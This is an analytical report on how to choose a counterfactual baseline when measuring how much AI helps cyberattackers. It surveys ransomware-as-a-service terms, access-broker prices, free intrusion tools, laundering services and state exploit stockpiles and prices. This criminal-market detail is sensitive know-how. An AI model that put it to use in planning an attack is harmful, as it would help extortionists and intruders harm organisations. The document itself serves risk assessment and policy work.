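# Cybercrime services and state hacking tools as the baseline for measuring AI uplift

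## What AI uplift is measured against

In discussions of AI risk, uplift is how much more an attacker can achieve with an AI system than the same attacker could without it. Estimating uplift therefore requires choosing a baseline for what the attacker could do without AI. Someone who wants to break into a company's network does not need to learn how, because they can buy or rent the necessary tools, access and labour through an established trade called cybercrime-as-a-service. Governments also keep their own hacking tools from one operation to the next. How much AI adds for such attackers depends on how much they would have used these services and tools anyway.

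Suppose a man with ordinary computer skills wants to extort money from a mid-sized company using ransomware, software that scrambles a victim's files so that the criminal can demand payment for unscrambling them. With help from an AI model, he has a 24% chance of collecting a ransom within six months. (The numbers in this example are invented.) How much has the model helped him?

Suppose a would-be attacker has a 24 in 100 chance of success with an AI model's help. If he would otherwise have taught himself, with a 1 in 100 chance, the model has added 23 percentage points. If he would otherwise have used free security tools and tutorials, with a 5 in 100 chance, it has added 19. If he has some savings, he might otherwise have rented ransomware from a criminal operator and bought a way into the network from an initial access broker, who sells working entry into organisations' networks. If that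 would have given him a 20 in 100 chance, the model has added only 4 points. A critic could therefore report that the model multiplies his chances by 24, and its developer that it multiplies them by 1.2. Both calculations would be correct, but they use different baselines.

The example simplifies by treating AI only as a substitute for the bought tool. AI may also complement the tool by making it more useful, so someone who rents ransomware and also uses the model might do better than 24 in 100.

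### Uplift, capability and risk

Written out, uplift is a subtraction:

U = Y(with the AI system) − Y(baseline)

Here Y is any measure of what the attacker achieves, such as the chance of success or the number of victims. The attacker, the task and the measure must be the same in both terms. The second term is the counterfactual baseline, which is the situation without the AI system under assessment. This baseline may still include AI, since the attacker may have other models to use.

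Researchers try to estimate U with human uplift studies, which Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) define as studies that measure the effects of AI access on human performance through randomised controlled trials or similar methods. A trial measures a treatment effect, which can be zero or negative, for example when bad advice slows people down. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that the word "uplift" presumes an improvement, and documents how little the main organisations agree on what the term means. RAND, an American non-profit research organisation, has counted any increase in human performance that comes from access to AI. The UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) has used the term for help that bad actors might get with harmful tasks in the real world. OpenAI has rarely used it, and when it has, it meant the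 change in performance from one model version to the next, which is measured without human participants.

Raw capability is what a model can do in a test, such as the share of hacking exercises it solves, and unlike uplift it can be measured without a baseline. High capability can go with low uplift because the attacker could have got the same thing elsewhere, as the extortionist could, or because the attacker fails to get the capability out of the model. The trial in RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026, gave 157 participants cybersecurity challenges to measure how AI access affects what lower-skilled attackers can do. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) report in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that participants generally struggled even with AI, and that the uplift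 was not statistically significant. Their own follow-up found that the AI of April 2026 made offensive capabilities far more widely available than the language models of 2025 had, even to people with no special expertise. The two findings are compatible because the models had improved in the meantime, and an agent, which carries out a long task by itself, requires less of its user than a chatbot does. An assessor who relied on the trial alone would have been out of date within months of its end.

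Risk is a third quantity. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, define it as the combination of the likelihood and the severity of harm. They call capability an imperfect proxy for it, because the number of malicious actors, their willingness to use a model and society's preparedness also matter. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, break misuse risk into four factors, which amount to a product:

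R = N × A × p × D

N is the number of actors who carry out a given type of attack, A is the number of attempts each makes in a year, p is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and D is the damage from each success. The risk, R, is estimated first for actors who make little or no use of AI, then for actors with a model of a given capability. The difference is the marginal risk, which is what the model adds to the risk already present in the chosen baseline.

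Marginal risk depends on all four factors, so it can be large even when the uplift per attacker is small. For example, suppose 1,000 extortionists who already rent their tools each make two attempts a year, with a 20% chance of success and $500,000 of damage per success. They do $200 million of damage a year. If the model raises their chance of success to 24%, the damage rises to $240 million, a marginal risk of $40 million. If the model also brings in 500 people who would never have tried before, and they match the original extortionists in attempts, success rate and damage per success, the total rises to $360 million and the marginal risk to $160 million. The uplift for each of the original extortionists is still 4 percentage points. Total damage can also be large when the marginal risk is small, since $200 million of the damage in both cases would occur without the model.

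The main reason to measure the difference in risk rather than the total is that it is easier. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) observe in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that absolute risk is hard to quantify when catastrophes are rare and there is little evidence, but a comparison can be meaningful even when nobody knows the underlying probabilities.

### The stages of an intrusion

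The single number p covers a long series of steps. Attackers choose a target, research it and gain a first foothold in its network. They secure that foothold and raise their privileges from those of an ordinary user towards those of an administrator. They move from machine to machine until they reach something valuable. Then they steal, lock or destroy data, which is when the victim notices the attack, if at all. A spy may simply stay and read. An extortionist must also negotiate, collect the payment and turn it into money he can spend, and little of this work is hacking.

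An attack succeeds only if every stage it depends on succeeds, so its probability of success is the product of the probabilities at each stage, given success at the earlier ones. The bottleneck is the stage or resource that limits how many attacks succeed, and help with anything else increases that number much less.

The baseline can also differ between stages of an attack. Attackers can buy initial access to a network. In ransomware-as-a-service, an operator supplies ransomware that locks the files, along with supporting services that may include help with the negotiation, for a fee or a share of the ransom. The affiliate, who uses the service to carry out the intrusion, still has to move through an unfamiliar network without being removed from it. A model that writes excellent ransomware therefore gives the affiliate almost nothing new, while one that guides the affiliate through the network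 could help a great deal. Yet a test of writing malicious software would rank the ransomware-writing model higher.

### Five levels of attacker

"The attacker" has so far been one man of modest skill, but a baseline for him is no baseline for an intelligence service. A common way to name the difference is the scale of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, which Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND (2024) drew up with security experts for a report on protecting AI models from theft. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, reproduce the definitions, which come to this:

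| Level | People | Time | Budget for the operation | What they start with | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing in place | Hobbyists; untargeted attacks by better hackers |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure | Individual professional hackers |
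| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure | Well-known criminal groups; industrial spies; also insiders, who have fewer resources but real access |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources | Leading state-sponsored groups |
| OC5 | 1,000 people, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built over decades | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states |

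Each level includes the capacities of all those below it. The levels classify operations, not people, so a careless mass attack by a capable criminal group is an OC1 or OC2 operation. The amounts of people, time and money define each level, and the labels ("cybercrime syndicates", "amateur attempts") only illustrate it.

RAND acknowledges that its scale combines funding, expertise, workforce, infrastructure and prior access into one number. This does no harm for most purposes, but it matters for a study of bought tools because a buyer can get some of these things without the others. An extortionist who rents ransomware may have the skill of OC1 or OC2 while using tools that an OC3 group built, and the scale has no level for that combination. The scale is also less certain for OC4 and OC5, since RAND's experts agreed far less about what actors at those levels can do than about what actors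 at OC1 to OC3 can do.

### Where the marginal-risk approach came from

The idea of judging AI misuse by what it adds took its present form in an argument about open models, those whose weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) anyone can download. By early 2024 critics were warning that such models would help with cyberattacks, scams and biological weapons, and defenders were replying that the same help was already on the internet. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, thought that the two sides were talking past each other because they assumed different starting points. They borrowed from threat modelling, the practice in computer security of spelling out who might attack what and how, and proposed six steps:

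1. Identify the threat: the kind of misuse, how it would happen, who would do it and with what resources.
2. Establish the existing risk without open models.
3. Establish the existing defences without open models.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk on top of these.
5. Ask how easily defenders could adapt to the new risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The order of the steps matters because the fourth, which assesses marginal risk, depends on the second and third. Without the second step, an analyst who finds that a model gives out dangerous information cannot tell whether it merely repeats an encyclopedia. Without the third, an analyst who finds that a model writes convincing fraudulent emails may overlook the filters that stop such emails whoever wrote them. Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six.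 They added that this did not make the studies wrong, only insufficient to show an increase in risk.

Kapoor and colleagues used automated search for software flaws as their worked example for cybersecurity. Attackers already had fuzzers, programs that feed software odd inputs until something breaks, and Metasploit, a free toolkit for testing network security. Defenders could run the same tools first, and had layered protections and rewards for people who report flaws. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had automated the search with open models, and they judged the marginal risk low. But when they applied the same analysis to sexual images of real people made without their consent, they found a considerable marginal risk and no good defence.

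Kapoor and colleagues reached their verdict on cybersecurity in February 2024. They explicitly assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models would not upset the balance between attack and defence. The agents that Sperisen and colleagues tested two years later are a good reason to repeat the analysis. The method has held up better than the verdict, though Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that it does not weigh a model's benefits against its risks and cannot account for kinds of harm that nobody has thought of. Few people apply it, however. Most organisations do not systematically list misuse scenarios, which is the first step, according to Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. In November 2026, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) judged that most evaluations still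 failed to compare models systematically with existing tools and with proprietary models.

### The candidate baselines

Kapoor and colleagues also allowed for comparisons with something other than the status quo, such as a more restricted release of the same model. The assessor must therefore choose a baseline, and for cyberattacks there are five main candidates.

| Baseline | What the attacker has without the model under assessment |
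|---|---|
| No help | Only his own skill and what he can work out by himself |
| Public information and free tools | Web search, tutorials and security software that anyone can download |
| Purchased tools and services | Rented ransomware, bought network access, hired specialists, commercial hacking tools |
| Tools already held | Malicious software, infrastructure and ways of exploiting software flaws, kept from earlier operations |
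| Other AI models | AI systems already available, whether older, rival or free to download |

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that studies of cyber and weapons risks typically compare a model's outputs with what an internet search turns up. Search engines now have AI built in, so a control group limited to the internet may be getting AI help too. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, raises this problem for its own field. Whether the baseline should include existing AI models is disputed. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* uses "pre-AI" for baselines that leave out modern AI and "post-AI" for those that include the most risk-enabling models already available.

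Purchased tools, the third row, are seldom named as a separate baseline. Williams and colleagues list these possible baselines for advanced AI: human performance, the state of the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model and a competitor's model. Only the earlier state of the world includes purchased tools. Murray and colleagues' baseline also includes them indirectly, because its estimates rely on historical rates and incident reports, and many of the criminals in those reports rented or bought their tools. Baselines like these include the criminal market but don't separate out its effect on the result. A trial that gives its control group a browser and a few free tools leaves the market out, so it measures uplift for people who cannot or will not buy tools.

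## What criminals can buy instead of learning to hack

Anyone who uses the criminal market as a baseline has to know what is for sale, what it costs and how much of the attack the buyer still has to carry out. Forty years ago, a criminal who wanted a hacking tool usually had to write it.

### How tools became services

*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) traces the change through earlier research on cybercrime. In the 1980s and early 1990s, a few fairly skilled enthusiasts built their own tools and tried them on company and government networks, often with surprising success. The web then brought in many more people. Newcomers, known as "skids", started out with other people's tools, which they barely understood.

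A market for hacking tools grew up, and because the tools were hard to use, some people began selling help with setting them up and running them. As the tools improved and became more standard, their makers found they could earn more by selling the tool and the help together as a service. For example, a criminal who wants to flood a website with traffic until it stops working once needed both a tool and enough computers to send the traffic, but can now just name the website and pay a service to do it.

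Suppliers of cybercrime services now specialise. Some groups break into networks, and others rent out botnets (collections of hijacked computers). Parts of the work need so little skill that low-paid staff can do them. Most cybercrime today reuses ready-made code, website templates and fraud scripts.

Hughes and colleagues also describe two weaknesses in this economy. Criminals rarely discover new kinds of software flaw; academic researchers, security companies and governments find most of them. Criminals also struggle to automate dull work such as administration, customer service and turning the proceeds into spendable money, which keeps many of their businesses small. The account leaves out organised crime groups and states, so it fits a lone extortionist better than a large gang.

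### Ransomware for rent

The most complete service on the market is ransomware-as-a-service. Europol's *The evolving threat landscape* (2026) describes public programmes that almost anyone can join. Those who join, called affiliates, get software that assembles the ransomware. Depending on the operator, they may also get a botnet to spread it, tools for keeping access to a victim's network, storage for stolen data, help with negotiation and money laundering, and a website that publishes the data of victims who refuse to pay. The website matters because most ransomware groups now steal data as well as locking it, and many victims are more willing to pay to prevent publication than to recover their files. Criminals turn to operators for these sites and storage because both take a lot of resources to run.

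The affiliate no longer needs to know how to do certain things, mainly programming. Ransomware has to lock files so that only someone with the key can unlock them, and this is easy to get wrong. *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* (2026), a report on the whole ransomware economy by the cryptocurrency-tracing company Chainalysis, gives the example of VolkLocker, a strain whose faulty cryptography let some victims recover their files for free. The affiliate still has to do everything else, "from breach to extortion," as the security company Forescout puts it.

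Europol observed more than 120 active ransomware brands in 2025, but not all of them run public programmes. Some operators recruit only people they consider skilled and trustworthy, and closed groups such as Cl0p write their own software and carry out their own attacks. A beginner without contacts can rent only from the public programmes, so his baseline should exclude the rest.

The best evidence about such a programme's customers comes from LockBit, the most widely used ransomware in the world in 2022. An international police operation seized its servers in February 2024. That December its operator launched a simplified control panel, open to anyone who paid $777, according to the security company Trellix. In May 2025 someone broke into the panel and published its database. *Inside LockBit* (Castaño, Patsakis and colleagues, 2025) found 75 user accounts in the database, 62 of them labelled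 "newbie".

Gray, Manatova and colleagues (2025), in *From Lamborghinis to Ladas*, followed these users from registration to payment by matching the database against public Bitcoin transactions. Of the 75 users, 54 created at least one copy of the ransomware and 10 received a ransom. Over about four months, 18 victims paid a total of $2.46 million. One victim paid $2.1 million, and the other 17 paid about $20,000 each on average.

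These results are a rough guide to what people achieve with rented ransomware, but 10 in 75 is not a beginner's chance of success. Some users may never have seriously tried, and Castaño and colleagues think at least seven had been affiliates before the police operation. The service was also in poor shape after the operation. In the two years or so before it, 80 of LockBit's 194 affiliates (41%) had received a ransom, compared with 13% afterwards. Gray and colleagues report an even steeper fall in the share of compromised victims who paid, from 54% to 11.5%, but that comparison is doubtful because they give 80 as both the number of paying victims and the number of paid affiliates for the earlier period. Even on the affiliate figures, an assessor using LockBit as the baseline would have got a very different answer in 2023 than in 2025.

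Operators charge little upfront and take most of their payment from the ransom. Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q3 2025* gives the joining fee for LockBit's latest version, and Europol gives terms for two competitors.

| Service | Date | Payable in advance | Share of the ransom | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LockBit 4.0 | December 2024 to April 2025 | $777 | 20% | Gray and colleagues |
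| LockBit 5.0 | September 2025 | Deposit of about $500 | – | Check Point Research |
| Qilin | 2025 | – | 15% to 20% | Europol |
| DragonForce's extortion service, which analyses stolen data and drafts call scripts and letters to victims | August 2025 | – | Can exceed 20% | Europol |

Some affiliates may not pay the joining fee. Gray and colleagues found payments for only 10 of the 43 LockBit affiliates who registered with Bitcoin. They suggest that the operator waived or deferred some fees, or collected them another way. Affiliates owe the main charge only when a victim pays, so someone with almost no savings can rent ransomware.

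A criminal can also get ransomware for free. The program that assembles LockBit's ransomware leaked in 2022, and people outside the group have used it widely since. DragonForce built its own versions from the leaked code of LockBit and of Conti, a defunct group. Affiliates who still pay 20% of their ransoms presumably do so for the accompanying services, such as the negotiation site and storage, and for a name victims recognize.

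### A way into the network

An initial access broker saves the affiliate the work of breaking in, for example by selling him a working login. The affiliate still has to carry out the later stages of the intrusion.

The average price of access to a company's network fell from about $1,427 in early 2023 to $439 in early 2026, according to Darkweb IQ, a cybercrime prevention firm whose figures Chainalysis published. SANS, a security training organisation, gives an average of $671 for 2025. Darkweb IQ attributes the fall to automation and a glut of stolen passwords, which have led to an "oversupply of cheap but operationally constrained inventory", as quoted in The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*. This means that much of the access on sale is of limited use to the buyer. Access with administrator-level control of a large company's network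 still sells at a premium. An assessor costing an attack on a mid-sized company therefore can't simply use the $439 average.

Brokers as a group earn very little compared with the people they supply. Chainalysis traced at least $14 million in payments to brokers in 2025 and about $820 million in ransom payments, nearly 58 times as much. Both figures are probably too low, because tracing firms count only what they can prove with near certainty (Marrinan, 2026, *Crypto crime, caveats & clarity*). Chainalysis expects its 2025 ransom total to approach or pass $900 million as it identifies more payments.

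The ratio is a poor measure of what any one buyer can expect, although Chainalysis takes it to suggest a substantial return on buying access. Many ransomware attacks involve no broker, some of the brokers' customers are not ransomware affiliates, and brokers buy from one another. The ratio also leaves out the affiliates' labour and other costs, and it doesn't show how many purchases led to no ransom. Chainalysis estimates that only 28% of victims paid in 2025, possibly the lowest share on record.

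Timing gives some evidence that bought access is used in ransomware attacks. Chainalysis looked at the 30 days after the days in 2025 when brokers received the most money. Ransom payments rose above their average almost immediately, and the number of American victims named on the criminals' websites rose after a lull of about ten days. Affiliates who buy access and use it within weeks would produce a pattern like this, but so would a general increase in crime. A general increase would better explain why payments rose so quickly, since an attack and a negotiation take time.

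Much of the access that brokers sell comes from stolen passwords. Criminals collect these in bulk with infostealers, malicious programs that copy saved passwords and other data from infected computers, and then trade them. Cloudflare's *Black Basta's blunder*, an analysis of leaked chats from the ransomware group Black Basta, describes how brokers search these huge collections for accounts on companies' remote-access systems and sell what they find to ransomware groups. In June 2026, an international police operation against three malware services recovered 27 million stolen logins (Fadilpašić, 2026, *'27 million stolen login credentials have been recovered'*).

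An affiliate who buys stolen passwords directly doesn't need to know how to steal them, but he has to do the broker's job of finding the useful ones himself. Many will be out of date, belong to nobody worth extorting, or not work without a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to the owner's phone. Europol says specialised criminal markets also sell tools for getting round such codes.

### Exploits, disguise and phishing kits

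An affiliate can get in through a flaw in the victim's software instead of buying a login. If the flaw is already public, someone else has often written an exploit for it. The affiliate still has to find an organisation that hasn't installed the fix and get the exploit to work there.

Ransomware groups follow such flaws closely. The security firm VulnCheck found 62 catalogued flaws in Black Basta's chats, according to Cyclonis' *Massive Black Basta Leak Exposes the Inner Workings of a Ransomware Giant*, though members did not necessarily use every flaw they discussed. Some operators may soon include exploits in the rental. Europol reports that Qilin seems to be automating attacks on flaws in one manufacturer's remote-access devices, which would let its affiliates skip this work too. Zero-days are much rarer in this market. Cl0p has repeatedly used them, but it is a closed group, so its exploits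 are not an option for a beginner.

Antivirus software recognises known malicious programs, so criminals pay specialists to repackage theirs until common products miss them. This saves the buyer a good deal of programming and of studying how detection works. But the repackaging becomes less effective as security companies learn to recognise the new version, and it doesn't hide what the intruder does once inside. Ransomware operators also build some protection into their own programs. Castaño and colleagues show that LockBit's third version had more ways of evading defences than its second.

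Other services disguise the attacker. "Bulletproof" hosting companies ignore complaints and court orders about what their customers do. Residential proxies pass a criminal's traffic through devices in ordinary homes, so it looks like a legitimate user's. With these services, a criminal needs to know less about staying anonymous, but a careless one can still reveal his identity.

A phishing kit typically contains a copy of a real login page and software that collects whatever victims type into it, so the buyer doesn't have to do the web design or programming. He still has to decide whom to deceive, get his messages past the filters and use the stolen logins before anyone notices. Suppliers also sell help with some of these tasks. In October 2025, police in several European countries arrested seven people who had rented out phone numbers from 40,000 SIM cards, mostly for frauds that involved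 phishing. Customers had used the numbers to open more than 49 million online accounts, according to Europol.

Choosing victims takes work even for an established group. Black Basta's members looked up companies' revenue and key employees on LinkedIn and in commercial business databases. eSentire's *Initial Takeaways from the Black Basta Chat Leaks* counted 380 different links to one of these databases in the group's messages. The information was cheap and legal to buy, but someone still had to read it and pick a target.

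Public price data is much better for ransomware and network access than for exploits, disguise services and phishing kits, so any figure for the cost of a complete attack involves some guesswork.

### Tools that cost nothing

Criminals often use free software for the middle of an intrusion, between the first login and the launch of the ransomware. Castaño and colleagues list the tools that LockBit's affiliates use. Mimikatz extracts passwords from a computer that the intruder already controls. PowerShell Empire manages computers after a break-in. PsExec, which Microsoft gives away to network administrators, runs programs on other machines. Affiliates have also used FreeFileSync, an ordinary file-copying program, to copy data out of victims' networks. The best-known paid product on the list is Cobalt Strike, which its maker sells to professional security testers.

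Defenders and administrators have legitimate uses for most of these programs, so they stay openly available when police shut down a criminal service. They belong in the criminal baseline as much as anything sold on a criminal market. A model that writes a new password extractor saves an affiliate no work, since he can already download one.

The free tools don't supply judgement about which machine to try next, or what to do when the usual method fails. Castaño and colleagues mention manuals and guidance from ransomware developers, but a manual can't cover every network. An affiliate with money can also look for an experienced partner, who will want a share of the ransom.

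### Turning a ransom into money

Victims usually pay ransoms in cryptocurrency. Anyone can inspect Bitcoin transactions, so a criminal who wants to spend a ransom has to hide where it came from. He can pay a laundering service to do this. A mixer, for example, combines many people's coins so that it is hard to tell whose money went where. The customer doesn't need to understand how investigators trace payments, but he has to trust the launderer with his money and eventually turn the cryptocurrency into cash or goods without revealing who he is.

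These services risk being shut down by police. Police closed Cryptomixer in November 2025, after it had mixed more than €1.3 billion in Bitcoin since 2016, according to Europol. In June 2026 they dismantled AudiA6, which laundered ransomware payments (Palmer, 2026, *Ransomware Crypto Laundering Platform Taken Out by FBI and Europol*).

Criminals laundered more than $82 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, including $16.1 billion through Chinese-language networks, according to Chainalysis figures in Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026). Known ransoms that year came to about 1% of the total, so a shortage of laundering capacity is unlikely to hold ransomware back. Cashing out can still be a barrier to growth, as Hughes and colleagues say, because each gang has to find a launderer it can rely on while the police keep shutting launderers down.

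### Who gets what from one ransom

Suppose a company pays a LockBit affiliate $60,000, about the median ransom Chainalysis found for 2025. In most ransomware programmes, the operator would collect the money and pass on the affiliate's share. LockBit instead has the affiliate collect the money and pass on the operator's share.

He then owes the operator 20%, or $12,000. In the cases that Gray and colleagues traced, the operator received its share within 24 hours of the victim's payment. The affiliate has a strong reason to pay because only the operator has the program that unlocks the victim's files, and the operator withholds it until the commission arrives. The affiliate usually moves his $48,000 on quickly through other wallets or a mixer, according to the security company Gen Digital, while the operator tends to leave its commission untouched.

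The affiliate had already paid the other suppliers. At the average price for 2025, the broker received $671 for access, and may have spent some of it on stolen passwords. The operator charged $777 to join. The affiliate had therefore spent about $1,450, plus the cost of hosting and disguise, before he saw any return.

The same two items cost about $940 with the $500 deposit for LockBit 5.0 and the average access price of early 2026, just under the $1,000 that RAND's scale allows for an operation at OC1, the lowest level. Alex Williams writes in the opinion article *Acting in Self-Defense* that starting a cybercrime business often costs under $500, but gives no source. All these sums cover a single attempt. Since most victims don't pay, an affiliate who relies on brokers will probably have to buy access several times for each ransom he collects.

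About 1% of this ransom went to the broker, 20% to the operator and most of the rest to the affiliate. Operators compete for affiliates and leave them four-fifths of the proceeds. Brokers accept lower prices every year as they compete for buyers. We would expect this if people who can take an intrusion from the first login to a ransom were scarcer than software or access.

Gray and colleagues also see a shortage of talent in LockBit's records. Most users created ransomware, which the panel does for them, but only 13% of the copies led to a compromised victim. This figure exaggerates the failures, because affiliates often made several copies for the same target. The affiliate's 80% pays for his skill, but it also compensates him for failed attempts and the risk of arrest.

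## What states already hold, reuse or buy

A ransomware affiliate rents software and usually needs a new way into each victim's systems, while a government's hackers can keep the tools they used last time. The exploits, malware and infrastructure that government hackers hold and reuse form a state toolchain, and some states have a far better one than others. The baseline without AI therefore depends on where a state gets its tools.

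Without AI, a leading cyber power would keep using its own exploits and malware, and its staff would replace any it lost. Some states hire private contractors, who share tools among themselves and download others for free. Agencies in those states would still order intrusions from contractors, at the price they charge for human work. Other states buy a finished product, usually phone spyware, from a company that also keeps it working. They would renew the contract or look for another seller, and go without if nobody would sell to them.

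One government can hold, reuse and buy tools at the same time. China has groups that develop their own exploits as well as contractors who hack for local police. An assessor therefore needs a baseline for the particular operation rather than for the country as a whole.

### How long a stock of exploits lasts

A zero-day is worth keeping because it works even on a target that installs every update. It loses most of that value once someone else finds the flaw and the software's maker fixes it. The best public data on how often this happens come from *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND study that used records of 207 exploits a private research group developed between 2002 and 2016. According to Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, the group's members were active in both the legitimate market and the "gray" market, which supplies governments.

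The exploits lasted 6.9 years on average after the group discovered the flaws. A quarter lasted less than 18 months, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. Ablon and Bogart found no feature of a flaw that predicted how long it would last, though they had too few cases to rule one out.

In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed 5.7% of the stock. An average life of 6.9 years implies a larger loss, about 13% a year if the loss rate is constant. The 5.7% is a median of yearly rates that varied widely, which may explain part of the gap. On these figures, a state with 20 exploits would lose between one and three a year. Exploits the group had bought from outsiders lasted only 1.4 years on average, so a state that relied on such purchases would have to replace about half its stock every year.

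An exploit can also stop working on new versions of a program because programmers happened to rewrite the vulnerable code without anyone noticing the flaw. Even an undiscovered zero-day therefore needs some maintenance.

Once the group's researchers had a flaw they could exploit, they needed a median of 22 days to write a working exploit. They finished 71% of exploits within a month, but 10% took more than 90 days and one took 955 days. These figures don't cover the search for the flaw, the test equipment or the work of fitting an exploit into a current operation. Ablon and Bogart conclude that most of a zero-day's cost reflects scarcity rather than labour.

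All this is part of a tool's replacement cost, which a state faces when a patch or public exposure forces it to build or buy a new one. *What Is a Bug Worth?* (Ellis, 2026) expresses the same idea by defining a flaw's value as what a particular buyer expects to gain from lasting access, minus the costs of discovery, combination with other flaws, maintenance, exposure risk and aging.

A theft can expose several tools at once. Peter Williams, a manager at an American defence contractor, stole eight exploit components over three years and sold them to a Russian broker for up to $4 million. A US court sentenced him to 87 months in prison in February 2026 (U.S. Department of Justice, *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*). His employer, Trenchant, makes such tools only for the US government and its allies (Zero Day, *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's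 Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced*). Williams admitted costing the company $35 million. The US Treasury, as quoted by MeriTalk, says the broker resold the tools to at least one unauthorised user. The tools may still have worked after that, but their owners could no longer count on being the only ones who had them.

RAND's data end in 2016, and AI has since changed how people look for software flaws. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* dates the first previously unknown flaw found by an AI model to 2024. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, found more than 500 such flaws. Its successor, Mythos, found thousands of serious or critical flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

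States may have been holding some of the flaws that defenders are now fixing. The online essay *Will intelligence agencies and hackers be incentivized to burn their stockpiled 0-days* discusses whether agencies will rush to use their exploits before the flaws are fixed. It also gives reasons to doubt this, including that the flaws AI finds may overlap little with the most valuable ones people have found. Joos (2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck traced 1,061 flaws published in the first half of 2026 to AI-assisted discovery and could confirm attacks on only 14. These figures don't settle whether states held the other flaws, because an agency that uses its exploits carefully leaves no confirmed attacks.

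A baseline for a leading power should therefore specify whether the defenders have AI. If they do, a state without AI would lose exploits faster than the rate in RAND's data. An AI system that only kept the state's stock at the old level would then count as uplift.

### Contractors and shared tools

In February 2024 someone posted documents and thousands of chat messages from i-Soon, a Chinese company that hacks for the country's police, intelligence service and army. Two employees confirmed the leak, according to PBS. The documents show that i-Soon competed for small contracts from many agencies and that its staff complained about their pay. One document lists targets and the fees for hacking them. SentinelOne's *Unmasking I-Soon* found that data from Vietnam's economy ministry brought in $55,000 and data from other ministries brought in less.

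An American indictment from March 2025 gives more prices, though its contents are allegations. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *10 Chinese Nationals Charged With Large-Scale Hacking Of U.S. And International Victims*, i-Soon charged between $10,000 and $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into. Its customers included at least 43 bureaus of the intelligence and police ministries. Sometimes it stole data on its own initiative, then looked for a bureau to buy it. It also sold software for phishing, cracking passwords and taking over accounts on the social network X, and it trained police staff to hack for themselves.

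A Chinese police bureau with no hackers of its own could thus get into someone's inbox for a five-figure sum. It paid for inboxes that i-Soon had already hacked, so the contractor bore the cost of failed attempts, much as a ransomware operator does when it waits for its share of a ransom. However, an assessor can't calculate a probability of success from the prices, because they don't show how often i-Soon failed.

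The contractors can also use tools other than their own. Recorded Future's *Attributing I-SOON* links i-Soon to several groups that researchers track under separate names, including RedAlpha, RedHotel and POISON CARP. SentinelOne adds that Chinese groups share malware and ways of managing infrastructure so extensively that it is hard to tell them apart. i-Soon's chats also show the police ministry giving companies proofs of concept, which are demonstrations that a flaw is exploitable (*Behind the doors of a Chinese hacking company, a sordid culture*).

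The same may be true of finished exploits. Only the best-resourced groups used to have zero-days, and they guarded them closely. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski et al., 2026), a yearly review by Google's threat researchers, found that more and more Chinese groups attack a flaw soon after it becomes public. The review suggests that these groups are writing and sharing exploits faster. Groups working separately from the same public information could produce a similar pattern, but either way, many groups soon have an exploit for the flaw.

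The tools in circulation are often ordinary. PBS reports that the i-Soon leak revealed nothing especially novel or potent. The contents of a hacker's workstation, which the magazine *Phrack* analysed in August 2025, give a more detailed picture. *Phrack* attributed the workstation to a member of Kimsuky, a North Korean group. TrendAI's *Edge Under Siege* says the owner was more likely a China-aligned hacker posing as a North Korean, partly because the owner read Chinese without translation tools and stopped work on Chinese holidays.

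The workstation held private malware for Ivanti's remote-access devices, from a family that a Chinese espionage group uses. It also held Ghidra, a free tool for taking programs apart, and Mythic and Havoc, free systems for controlling hacked computers. TrendAI interprets this mix as a sign of limited resources. It could equally mean that the free tools were good enough, and widely used tools make their users harder to identify.

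States don't always need secret flaws either. Many offensive operations, and perhaps most, use known ones, according to Ablon and Bogart. The Chinese group whose malware was on the workstation began attacking one Ivanti flaw in March 2025, about a month after Ivanti fixed it. Attackers in general have the most success with a flaw in the two years after it becomes public, according to an advisory quoted in Schneier on Security's *Most of 2023’s Top Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Zero-Days* (2024). A baseline that includes only a state's zero-days therefore leaves out much of its operators' work.

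### Buying exploits and spyware

A state that lacks enough hackers or time can buy exploits from brokers. Brokers publish the prices they offer researchers, and TrendAI collected the price lists available in early 2026. The most complete list comes from Crowdfense, a broker in the United Arab Emirates that sells to institutional clients.

| What the exploit does | Crowdfense's offer |
|---|---|
| Takes over an iPhone without any action by its owner | $5 million to $7 million |
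| Does the same to an Android phone | $5 million |
| Does the same to a Windows computer | $1 million |
| Runs an attacker's code on a Microsoft Exchange email server | $250,000 |
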